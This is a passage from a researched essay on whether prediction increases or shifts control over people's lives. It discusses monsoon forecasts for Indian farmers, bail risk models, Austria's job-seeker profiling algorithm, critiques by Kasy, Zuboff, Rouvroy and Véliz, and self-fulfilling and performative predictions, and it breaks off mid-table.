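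The farmer must also be free to weigh the forecast and reject it. If her landlord makes her follow the forecast that is right 52 percent of the time, her average falls to 66.9, which is less than she would get with no forecast. She loses just as much if nobody forces her but she trusts that forecast too much, believing it is right 80 percent of the time.

Finally, the payoffs have to reflect what matters to her. Suppose her family goes hungry in any year when her payoff is below 50. If she always plants late, she never gets less than 60, and she may well prefer that to an average of 79.2 with an occasional hungry year. An economist would answer that the table should then include the harm of going hungry, which is a good answer if she fills in the table. If a lender fills it in and decides for her by average harvest, the same forecast helps the lender but harms her.

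Nowotny and the economists disagree about whether these conditions hold, since nobody disputes the arithmetic. Nowotny thinks that forecasts change what they describe and that people forget how uncertain forecasts are. Those who worry that prediction moves power from some people to others doubt that it serves the aims of the people it affects. The conditions may hold for a farmer with a rain forecast but not for a defendant with a risk score, so a general argument for or against prediction can't settle much.

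### Monsoon forecasts in India

Weather forecasting is the economists' strongest case. The monsoon reaches the Indian state of Telangana in June on average, but the date has a standard deviation of about 20 days, and farmers have to commit land and money before it arrives. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent, even if the same amount of rain falls over the season.

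The researchers ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in 2022, with about five farming households in each. They offered a forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and neither in the remaining 100. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany about 40 days before the rains. Staff told farmers that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. The researchers asked the farmers when they expected the monsoon, before and after giving the forecast.

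That year's forecast was for an average monsoon, and it proved correct. Farmers who received it had expectations 26 percent closer to the monsoon's actual arrival date than farmers in the comparison villages. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary of the trial by a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that farmers who had expected early rains before the forecast cut the land they planted by 22 percent. Those who had expected late rains planted 21 percent more land and were 36 percent more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers whose expectations had been about right did not change how much land they planted or how likely they were to grow a cash crop.

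Burlig and colleagues combined land, crops and spending into an index of investment. The index rose by 0.31 standard deviations among farmers who had expected late rains, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). It fell by 0.08 among those who had expected early rains, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256), but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

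The forecast also left people somewhat better off. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). For comparison, other researchers had found a gain of 0.02 from emergency loans and 0.11 from a large irrigation scheme. Farmers who had expected early rains seem to have moved some effort into other businesses. The number running one was 43 percent higher, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

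These farmers gained control in the sense defined at the start. They learned something, adjusted in line with what they already believed, and came closer to what they wanted. They also knew the forecast's record and moved only part of the way towards it, so they do not seem to have treated a probable outcome as inevitable. But the forecast also reduced their disagreement about the date. This was an advantage when the forecast was right, but in a year when it was wrong, many of them would make the same mistake.

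The trial is also limited to one season, with an average monsoon and a correct forecast of when the rains would start. Floods that nobody had forecast hit many of the villages in early July, and farmers who had planted more because of the forecast harvested more but did not make higher profits. When the researchers left out the flooded farms, profits followed investment more closely.

Farmers in the trial who expected an early or average monsoon invested more once they had insurance, although it gave them no information about the weather. Insurance can therefore also give people more control over an uncertain harvest, and a country could reasonably spend money on both insurance and prediction.

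The forecast came from a statistical method that looks for tipping points in climate data, not from AI as people now use the word. Burlig and colleagues tested what a good forecast does for farmers, whatever method produced it. EPIC India, part of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, carries a report that describes forecasts in the same two districts as AI-based. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, it gives net savings of up to 560 dollars per farmer in the best cases.

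India has since sent out AI forecasts on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2025 the agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers forecasts of when the rains would start, up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Researchers tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoons, then combined the two best, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with Indian rainfall records.

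The year was a good test of the combined forecast, because the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. Most people had expected the rains to be early elsewhere too, but the forecast had predicted the pause. Earlier public forecasts would have been less useful to these farmers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that most gave only the date for Kerala, at India's southern tip, and Burlig and colleagues cite research which found that this date has almost no correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere.

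Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* (kharif is the rainy-season crop) reports that 31 to 52 percent of farmers surveyed by telephone in two states had changed their planting decisions. The surveys suggest that many farmers used the forecast, but they can't show that it made anyone better off, because they relied on what farmers said and had no comparison group. The Nobel-winning economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative that evaluated the models, estimated that such forecasts are likely to earn farmers more than 100 dollars for each dollar the government spends. His estimate is a projection, not a measurement of the 2025 season.

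Thirty-eight million people can also affect one another in ways that farmers in 100 villages can't. If a forecast of a long season leads a large share of them to plant cotton, the price of cotton may fall. The forecast would then affect how much they earn from the crop, even though it still wouldn't affect the rain.

Nowotny is probably right that many people forget about the odds that a forecast will be correct, but the organisers say the farmers liked to know them. When designing the messages, the team therefore looked for models that could give probabilities.

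The ministry also had some control over the system. It worked with models that Google and the European centre had made public, according to the acknowledgements in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). The University of Chicago team says such models can run on desktop computers. A government that can compare models, combine them and correct them against its own rainfall data depends less on any one supplier. Outlook Business reports that the India Meteorological Department has developed its own model to forecast the local start of the monsoon. Individual farmers have no such control over the system, though they can ignore the text messages it sends.

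### Algorithms against human forecasters

The economists' case gets stronger as forecasts improve, at least while people remain free to reject the forecasts. Evidence that statistical rules can predict better than experts goes back at least to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A well-known modern example is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges there had to decide whether to release people awaiting trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

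The researchers fitted a model to records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although their cases are similar on average. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They then used the model to choose which of these people to detain as well, until the total detained matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results.

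In the simulation, following the model instead of the judges could have cut failures to appear by up to about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released did not return to court.

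The study simulates what would happen if courts followed the model's ranking, but real judges who are given risk scores often don't follow them. It also measures success mainly by whether defendants return to court, so if a judge released a man with a high score because his children depend on him, the decision would be scored as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and tested several other aims, such as preventing violent crime and reducing racial disparities, and the model still did better than the judges. They showed that judges predicted poorly, but they could not show that judges lacked what the economists call judgment.

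In this case, the court gained more control. If the city had used the model to jail fewer people, thousands of defendants would have been free to go home and work or prepare their defence, but they would have had no more say in the decision to jail or release them.

AI has improved greatly since 2018, most clearly in weather forecasting. The European centre reports that its AI model outperforms the best physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and by up to 20 percent on some. But a model that is good at one kind of forecast may not be good at another. According to the University of Chicago account, researchers did not know before the Indian tests whether AI models that did well one or two weeks ahead could predict the monsoon at all.

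Forecasts of elections, wars and economic figures are harder to compare, because there is less data and each event happens once. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a test that asks language models and people about future events. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

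In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, still outperformed language models. After adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since the report, so the superforecasters' lead may not have lasted until late 2026.

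Even if the best models come to predict better than the best people, people's control will not increase as much. Someone who learns that a war is 30 percent likely can do little about it unless she runs a government or can move her family. Farmers gained from the monsoon forecast because they received it while they could still change what they planted.

### Predictions that people can act on

Unlike the farmers, who could not change the date of the rains, doctors often want to change the predicted event itself. Esposito and colleagues use cancer treatment to argue that a predicted future can still be open. Their argument is in effect a reply to Nowotny, though they do not mention her.

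The argument starts from Luhmann's distinction between the present future, which is the future as people calculate it today, and the future present, which is what arrives. Ordinary probabilities belong to the present future, but Esposito and colleagues claim that an algorithm refers directly to the structures of the future present, because it can find patterns that no observer knew of or can understand. This claim is hard to accept as it stands. The algorithm's patterns also come from data that exist today, and Esposito and colleagues admit that events can always prove the prediction wrong. Their medical example is convincing even without this claim.

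Doctors call a genetic finding "actionable" if it probably causes disease and they can do something about it. The term dates from 2005, and it spread as the price of sequencing a human genome fell from more than $10 million in 2006 to less than $1,000 in 2021. Genetic testing used to be mainly for healthy people with inherited mutations, who learned the risk shared by everyone with the same mutation. To choose a treatment, oncologists now also look for mutations that have arisen in people who already have cancer.

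They do this with biomarkers, measurable features of the body that indicate something about health. A prognostic biomarker indicates how a disease will probably develop, while a predictive biomarker, in the medical sense, indicates whether a particular treatment is likely to work. The same mutation can be both. For example, mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes raise a healthy person's risk of breast cancer, and in patients they can indicate that the cancer may return. They also identify patients suitable for drugs called PARP inhibitors.

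A patient who knows only that her cancer may return is a little like the characters in Elias Canetti's play *The Numbered*, whose names are the ages at which they will die. When she learns that a drug is likely to work for her, she has a forecast of what would happen if she took it. She can believe this forecast completely without becoming fatalistic, because the outcome still depends on her choice. Nowotny's argument that a forecast makes people treat a possibility as settled does not apply to this kind of forecast. The patient also still has to use what economists call judgment, by deciding whether the likely benefit is worth the side effects.

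Many patients get less than this, however. Oncologists sort mutations into tiers by how much they can do about them. In tier 1A, an approved drug acts on the mutation, and in tier 1B, the drug is still experimental. In tier 2, the only available drugs target other molecules in the same biological pathway. Tier 3 covers mutations whose significance is unknown, so sequencing gives these patients something new to worry about but no new treatment option.

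Esposito and colleagues further concede that oncologists must make decisions using algorithms whose steps they do not fully understand, and may find an explanation only after trying the treatment. They also accept that the future remains unknowable. They follow Luhmann in treating forecasts as provisional, and think the value of forecasts lies in how quickly people can correct them when things turn out differently. If so, prediction keeps the future open only where someone compares forecasts with results and can change course. An oncology department that follows its patients closely can do this, but a court cannot do it for the defendants it detains.

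They also quote a definition of actionable information as what practitioners are "able (or obliged) to act on". A doctor who is able to act on a finding can discuss it with the patient and decide not to act on it, so the proof that information cannot hurt applies to her choice. The proof no longer applies if hospital rules or fear of a lawsuit oblige her to act and the patient finds it hard to refuse.

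Someone also has to decide which actions a prediction will suggest. The tiers list drugs, so a patient who would rather stop treatment will not find that option among them. In *Actionable predictions*, a study of the people who design crime prediction systems, Heimstädt and Egbert argue that predictions are actionable because designers deliberately make them so, rather than by nature. A cancer patient can at least tell her doctor that the suggested action does not suit her, but the people affected by a police crime forecast may not even know that it exists.

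## The view that prediction moves control from some people to others

Some software companies score rental applicants for landlords. In a hypothetical case, one such company chooses to have its model predict eviction lawsuits because court records are cheap to collect. One applicant's previous landlord sued to evict her after she withheld rent over a broken boiler. She gets a poor score, and the landlord rents the flat to someone else.

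Asking whether "people" gained or lost control here would not help much, because the outcome differs for the landlord, the applicant and the company. The landlord is more likely to avoid lawsuits, as he wanted. The applicant has lost a flat and doesn't know why. The company has decided for both of them that a tenant who ends up in court over a boiler is a bad risk. The landlord keeps his boilers in good repair, so he might have disagreed if asked.

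Writers who hold the third view therefore want to identify the person the prediction is about, the official or firm that uses the score, and whoever chooses what the model predicts and what it is used for. Nowotny's claim that "we" lose agency and economists' claim that decision makers gain control can both be true of the same flat.

### Who chooses the objective

*The Means of Prediction* (2025), by the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy, is mainly about who chooses the goals of AI systems. Kasy describes an AI system as a device for making some measurable number as large as possible, such as clicks on advertisements or repaid loans. He sees a conflict between the people who choose the number and the people who live with the results, which he thinks popular stories about humans against machines hide. In his account, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs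 makes the choice. He calls these resources the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call the choice of objective a matter of judgment, but they left open whose judgment counts. An invented example shows how much this matters. An employment office has 100 places on a training course and three groups of 100 job seekers, and a model predicts how many in each group will find work.

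| Predicted prospects | Find work without the course | Find work with the course |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 83 |
| Medium | 45 | 53 |
| Low | 15 | 22 |

If the office wants to get as many people as possible into work, it trains the medium group and gets eight extra jobs. If it thinks a job for someone with low prospects is worth 1.5 times as much as a job for anyone else, it trains the low group, because seven jobs then count as 10.5. If the ministry judges courses by the share of participants who find work, the office gets the best result by training the high group, whom the course helps least. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so a more accurate model would not settle who should get the course.

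Kasy wants democratic control, meaning that the people a system affects have a say in its objective. The choice would still be hard, because job seekers with medium prospects want a different objective from those with low prospects, and the group that loses the vote still goes without a course.

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google found they were collecting more data about their users than they needed to run their services. They used the surplus to predict what people would do, and sold the benefit of those predictions to advertisers and other businesses. In her account, the buyers wanted certainty, and the surest way to predict what someone will do is to get her to do it, so the companies had a reason to start steering people. Her best-known example is the phone game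 Pokémon Go, which led players to shops and restaurants that had paid for their visits.

In this account, users are not the customers and do not choose what the system is for. They get free services such as maps and email, but a firm that profits when behaviour is predictable has little reason to want its users to change their minds. Zuboff says that people have a "right to the future tense", meaning that they should be able to intend something and then carry it out without a firm having arranged the result.

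The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 that Zuboff believes too much of what these firms tell their advertisers, and that their power comes mainly from monopoly. He may be right that steering works less well than Zuboff thinks, but that is a question for experiments. Even if it works badly, the firm can see the predictions and set the objective, and the user can't.

### Acting on people without arguing with them

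Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, focuses more on how institutions govern than on profit. In 2013 she and the philosopher Thomas Berns described what they called algorithmic governmentality, adapting Michel Foucault's word for the ways authorities direct people's conduct. In their account, machines first collect data about everyone, often for no particular purpose. Software then searches the data for correlations, without anyone proposing an explanation. Finally, institutions use the resulting profiles to influence people's behavior in advance, often by changing their surroundings or options.

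A ban on drunk driving, by contrast, addresses a driver who can understand it, break it and later explain himself to a judge. If software in his car instead predicts that he is unfit to drive and locks the ignition, he has been given no order that he could disobey, and he has nobody to tell that he is taking his wife to hospital. The profile behind the prediction consists of correlations among fragments of many people's data, so he would hardly recognise himself in it if he saw it. Rouvroy describes a direct loss of agency, because the institution neither asks for the driver's reasons nor tries to change them.

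Speed bumps also ignore a driver's reasons, but few people find them sinister. Everyone can see them, they slow every driver alike, and residents can ask the council to remove them. Rouvroy's argument is therefore strongest against profiles that people cannot see and that single them out. It is weaker against offices that still talk to the people they score, if what those people say can change the result.

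### Does predictability mean control?

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further than the others. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book *Prophecy* (2026), she thinks that predictions about people are often exercises of power, whatever their makers believe. "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" is the lesson she most wants readers to remember, quoted in Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026).

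In one of her stories, an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France correctly predicted a lady's death, and the alarmed king planned to have him thrown out of a window. But first the king asked him when he, the astrologer, would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. The forecast gave the astrologer power because the king believed it, whether or not it was accurate. It favoured the weaker man, so predictions do not always move control towards those who already have it.

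Véliz also argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they will do. In her extreme example, it is easy to predict where someone will be tomorrow if you put her in jail. She thinks freedom and democracy survive only where the future is unpredictable.

The prisoner is predictable because she is controlled, but people can be predictable without being under anyone's control. Suppose you have a friend who never eats meat, pays her debts and would not cross a picket line. You can predict much of what she will do next week, and she is as free as anyone, because you are predicting from her own reasons. If she came to think that a strike was unjust, she would cross the line and your prediction would fail, whereas the prisoner will be in her cell tomorrow whatever she thinks. So whether someone is free depends on whether her behaviour would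 change if her reasons did, and you can't tell that from how often a forecaster is right.

Pollsters can often predict a landslide election, but the vote is still free if people could have voted otherwise and officials would have counted their votes. Unpredictability doesn't make people free either. A prisoner whose guards move her to a random cell every night can't predict where she will sleep tomorrow, but she is no freer as a result.

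A weaker version of the argument holds, because people can exploit what they can predict about others. An airline that knows a man will fly to his father's funeral at any price can charge him more, even though the decision to go is his own. An employer who could predict which workers were about to join a union could dismiss them first. The friend's predictability is harmless because the people who know her wish her well, or at least have no power over her. Being hard to predict gives some protection to people who depend on a firm or an office.

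Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, quotes a passage from the end of *Prophecy* that supports this more modest claim. Véliz writes that if nobody were trying to predict people's lives, there would be less interest in watching them, and so in controlling them. Her argument is about incentives and doesn't require every accurate prediction to be a sign of tyranny.

Her advice to individuals is less convincing. She suggests treating predictions as invitations to defy them, as the boxer Joe Frazier did in 1971 when he beat Muhammad Ali, who had forecast an easy win. Cohen complains in The Philosopher that the book recommends opting out of worldly power, which doesn't help people who need some of that power to change a bad future. Frazier could defy the forecast because he still got to fight, but someone whose training depends on an official's score may not get that chance.

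### Scoring job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, spent several years preparing to score everyone who registered as unemployed. It announced the system in October 2018, tested it, and planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Doris Allhutter, Florian Cech and colleagues reconstructed the system from the developer's papers, government documents and the AMS's answers to official inquiries. They studied the plans before the full rollout was due, so their work shows what the design allowed but doesn't measure its effects on people.

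Like the heart clinic, the system used logistic regression. It estimated two probabilities of each job seeker finding ordinary, unsubsidised work, and used them to place the person in one of three groups.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | At least a 66 percent chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B, medium prospects | Everyone else | The most, including expensive training |
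| C, low prospects | At most a 25 percent chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | Less, with an outside institution looking after them |

The model used age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairment, caring responsibilities, occupation, previous career, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. The model left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court. The developer actually fitted 96 separate models, one for each combination of the two probabilities, four kinds of job seeker (such as young adults and people with gaps in their records) and 12 points in a spell of unemployment.

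Austrians argued most about how the model treated sex. The version that the developer published as an illustration subtracted 0.14 from a woman's total before converting it to a probability. A man who scored exactly 66 percent would be in group A, but a woman with the same record would score about 63 percent and be in group B, where she would get more help. Near the lower cutoff, the deduction would work against her. If the long-term model used the same weight, a man on 27 percent would be in group B, but a woman with the same record would score about 24 percent and be in group C. Care duties counted only for women, and the head of the AMS explained that they hardly affected men's prospects in the data.

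The AMS told its critics that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may be accurate, but much of this reality is how employers behave, and the model turned it into a score for the job seeker. As Allhutter and colleagues point out, the law also let the AMS collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used no such data.

Government auditors were pressing the AMS to do more with its budget, which had stayed the same while the number of job seekers rose. The office hoped to become more efficient by spending less on expensive courses for people with high or low prospects, whom it thought the courses helped little, and more on those in between. But the model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from a course. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation for the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, found no systematic evidence that courses helped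 people with low prospects less than people with medium ones. Had the plan gone ahead, people in the low group, group C, would have lost training with little gain in efficiency.

The developer reported that between 81 and 91 percent of the people whom the tested models placed in group C belonged there. The other 9 to 19 percent found work that the models had predicted they would not find. The AMS said that it had set the thresholds so that most misclassified people would end up in group B, where they keep full support. It also had one good argument for using a model, which was that its advisers' estimates tended to be more pessimistic than the computed ones. Some job seekers might therefore have done better with a score than with an adviser's first impression. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the advisers may have just been more cautious. Neither side had evidence about whether the advisers'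 estimates or the model's served job seekers better.

Job seekers could do little about the result. An adviser was supposed to tell them their group and the main reasons for it. If they saw their prospects differently, the adviser had to record this in a written agreement but still chose the group. Job seekers had no formal procedure under the plans for demanding a justification. They also could do little to improve their scores, because they could not change most of the facts in the model, such as age and past employment. The Austrian Ombudsman Board pointed out that if the forecasts for group C kept coming true, this also meant the AMS had not managed to help those people.

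The legal dispute lasted five years. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS could find a proper legal basis for it. A federal court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that advisers made the final decision. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It relied on a ruling the European Union's top court had made that month about a German credit-scoring company. Under that ruling, a score that decisively guides what an official or a bank does next can itself count as an automated decision, which EU law generally forbids. The lower court had not established how much the score would guide advisers, so it had to reconsider the case.

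On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the Public Employment Service (AMS). Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did so because advisers kept full authority and could override the system using other information. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* recounts that the AMS had already deleted everything in autumn 2020, because the ban also covered the stored data. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that almost all of an innovation worth about 2.5 million euros had been lost. He said that the AMS would not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead.

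Throughout the case, the courts examined the adviser's power to overrule the score. That power gives a job seeker someone to persuade, which is worth having, but it gives her no control of her own over the decision. The outcome also did not depend on whether the AMS had chosen the right objective. The choice of objective is a problem for Kasy's remedy as well as for the AMS, because the pressure to save money came from public auditors and an elected government. Democratic control by the electorate as a whole may do little for the unemployed minority unless they have a separate say.

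### Handing people the controls

One common proposal is to let people adjust the algorithm themselves. A news app might have sliders for how much variety or bad news its reader wants to see. Pascal König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, argues that a drawback of this approach is that users have to learn to describe themselves in terms the software can calculate with, because it can't use preferences in any other form.

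König's examples include an assistant that looks through emails for meeting requests. It will sometimes miss a meeting and sometimes find one that isn't there, and its user can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. She has to decide how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed meeting, which she has probably never thought about. If she leaves the setting alone, she accepts a choice somebody else made. A news reader likewise has to express her values as quantities, including how much variety she wants. König compares this to a psychological test that users give themselves. The company can keep the answers, which may add to the profile it already has of her.

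He admits that the exercise can also benefit people. In one study he describes, people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food among charities. They had to say, for instance, whether a district's poverty should count twice as much as travel time. Some noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that setting explicit weights helped them reconcile their beliefs.

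People have always had to fit their wishes to someone else's categories, for example when filling in a tax return. A client also has to tell an architect what she wants in terms an architect can use, but she can say that the question is the wrong one, and a good architect will ask a different one. Someone using a slider can't object to the question in this way, and may not notice what they are missing. König cites research in which even controls that did nothing could make people more satisfied.

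His argument concerns services that people use for themselves. The Austrian job seeker had no sliders, and an office would probably not let her decide how much her age counts. She would gain more from being able to tell someone what the model left out and be moved to a different group as a result.

### Prediction that widens people's options

Despite the examples of the landlord's score and the Austrian plan, institutions can also use predictions to help the people they score. Allhutter and colleagues, who are critics of profiling, note that Australia, Ireland and Sweden use it to find people at high risk of long unemployment and give them extra support early. An adviser meeting a woman on her first day out of work may not realise that she is likely to still be looking in two years. If a model predicts this, the office can offer her retraining while she still has savings and contacts in her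 trade. She then has an option she would not have had without the prediction, and the office gets better results too.

This is a serious reply to Véliz and Rouvroy, because the same statistics could serve a different purpose from the one in Austria. The Austrian evaluation even suggests that the money would be at least as well spent on people with low prospects. But the purpose can change while the model stays the same. The AMS first presented its system as a way to support more job seekers on the same budget, and the ministry later described it as a source of savings. A job seeker who welcomed the score for its original purpose could not have withdrawn when that purpose changed.

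So the reply holds only if someone outside the office can find out what the scores are for and how often they are wrong, and can make the office change what it does. The Austrian developer published accuracy figures for only a few of its 96 models, which would not have been enough. The person scored also needs a right to contest the result and a real chance of changing it.

Even an employment office with good intentions can take a decision away from the people it helps. In Austria, job seekers lose their benefits if they don't take part in the programmes they are assigned. If an office uses a model to pick a man early for a retraining course, he gains an option as long as he can turn the course down, but if he would lose his benefits by refusing, he has less say in what he does next, though his chances of finding work may improve.

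## How a prediction can change what it predicts

The Austrian employment office planned to spend less on people its model predicted would stay out of work. If some of them had stayed out of work for lack of support, the model would have looked more accurate. The economists' proof that free information can't hurt assumes that forecasts have no such effect, whereas Nowotny's paradox assumes that they often do. To choose between them, it helps to know who has to respond to a prediction, how strongly, and whether anyone could detect the effect from the results.

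### Bank runs and option prices

In 1928 the American sociologists William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. It covers any false belief that people act on, even if acting on it doesn't make it true. For example, a man who thinks his 8:30 train leaves at 9:00 will miss it.

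Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described false beliefs that come true because people act on them. In his invented example, the Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it.

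Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made the definition stricter. Someone's belief must lead to an action that makes the belief true, and a different belief would have to lead to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, since drivers know that they do it only because everyone else does.

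Biggs's first condition casts doubt on one of Merton's examples. Merton argued that white Americans spent little on schools for black children because they thought the children were inferior, and then treated the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that this belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, correcting it would not have changed the schools. Scores can also serve as excuses. If an employment office has already decided to cut its courses, the model's forecasts make the cuts easier to defend but do not cause them.

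The condition about misunderstanding matters less for agency. A depositor can understand bank runs perfectly and still join the queue, because she may lose her savings if she stays at home. The wisdom Nowotny appeals to would therefore not have saved Merton's bank. Merton had little faith in education as a cure for such prophecies. He credited deposit insurance, which removed the reason to panic without requiring depositors to become any wiser. Bank suspensions in the United States averaged 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced the insurance. Congress also passed other banking laws, and the economy recovered, so the fall can't all be due to insurance.

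*An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) argues that the same process occurred in finance, where theory changed the markets it described. The economist Milton Friedman had called economic theory an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called financial theory an engine because it also altered markets. One of his main cases is the pricing of options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something later at a set price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of option prices in 1973, the year that the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. If traders buy options priced below what the theory predicts and sell those priced above it, prices move towards the predictions.

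MacKenzie distinguished degrees of performativity. In the weakest, people merely use a theory. In a stronger kind, their use of it has some effect. He used the name "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, only for cases where using a theory makes the economy more like the theory.

Using a model can also undermine its assumptions, an effect that MacKenzie and Bamford call "counterperformativity" in *Counterperformativity*. Suppose a model treats loans in different cities as unrelated risks, so every bank buys the same mixture of loans from many cities. When one bank gets into trouble and sells, the prices of all the loans fall together, and the risks are no longer unrelated. In *Systems Theory and Algorithmic Futures*, Esposito told Sold and Zimmermann that financial plans and predictions often fail partly because people have followed them.

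Such effects can make predictions seem more powerful than they are. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of what people do, so people trivially "perform" any theory they use there. He also quotes MacKenzie rejecting as "crude" the idea that an arbitrary option-pricing formula could become true if people with enough authority proposed it. A forecast may move the outcome only part of the way towards what it predicts, or away from it, and the size of the effect matters as much as its existence.

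### Three routes from a prediction to an outcome

A person may believe a prediction about herself and adapt to it. Merton describes a student so convinced that he will fail an exam that he spends more time worrying than studying. People can also adapt to get a better score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a research review, gives the hypothetical example of a patient who knows that her hospital gives extra care to patients at high risk of being readmitted soon, and who exaggerates her symptoms to get it. Computer scientists call this strategic classification and often treat it as a problem to overcome, but it also gives the patient a way to influence a decision she otherwise couldn't control.

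An institution can also act on a score that the person never sees. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. Unlike the student, she can't prevent this by refusing to be discouraged.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two hospital models whose predictions change what happens to patients. One predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high score and the patient dies, the death counts as a correct prediction, even if treatment would have saved him. The other predicts which patients will soon need to come back to hospital. Staff follow up those with high scores, and every patient who stays well as a result counts as a wrong prediction. Someone who compared the models only by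 accuracy might therefore keep the one that led to avoidable deaths instead of the one that helped patients.

The third route is through the data used to fit later models. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model rejects most applicants from one district, next year's data will include few people from there, and eventually perhaps none. A new model affects people only when someone believes its predictions or acts on them, so this route always depends on one of the other two. But it can make a mistake last, because the rejected applicants never get the chance to prove the model wrong. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the earlier paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) also count training language models on text from earlier models as this kind of feedback loop.

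### A forecast that makes itself accurate

Suppose an employment office tells all the job seekers in a town that they have the same chance, θ, of finding work within six months. A better forecast raises their morale, and they apply for more jobs. The share who find work is

0.2 + 0.5θ

If the office announces that nobody will find work, 20 percent still do. If it announces that everybody will, 70 percent do.

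The office first announces that 30 percent will find work, and 35 percent do. Its staff refit the model to the new results and announce 35 percent, and then 37.5 percent find work. Each round halves the distance to 40 percent. Once the office announces 40 percent, 40 percent find work, and an auditor would call the forecast perfectly calibrated.

In a second town, people try harder when the forecast is bad and relax when it is good, so the share who find work is 0.6 − 0.5θ. In a third town, people ignore the forecast, and 40 percent find work whatever the office announces. The results below assume that all three offices start at 30 percent and refit their models every year.

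| Year | Self-fulfilling town: forecast → result | Self-defeating town: forecast → result | Town that ignores the forecast: forecast → result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 → 35 | 30 → 45 | 30 → 40 |
| 2 | 35 → 37.5 | 45 → 37.5 | 40 → 40 |
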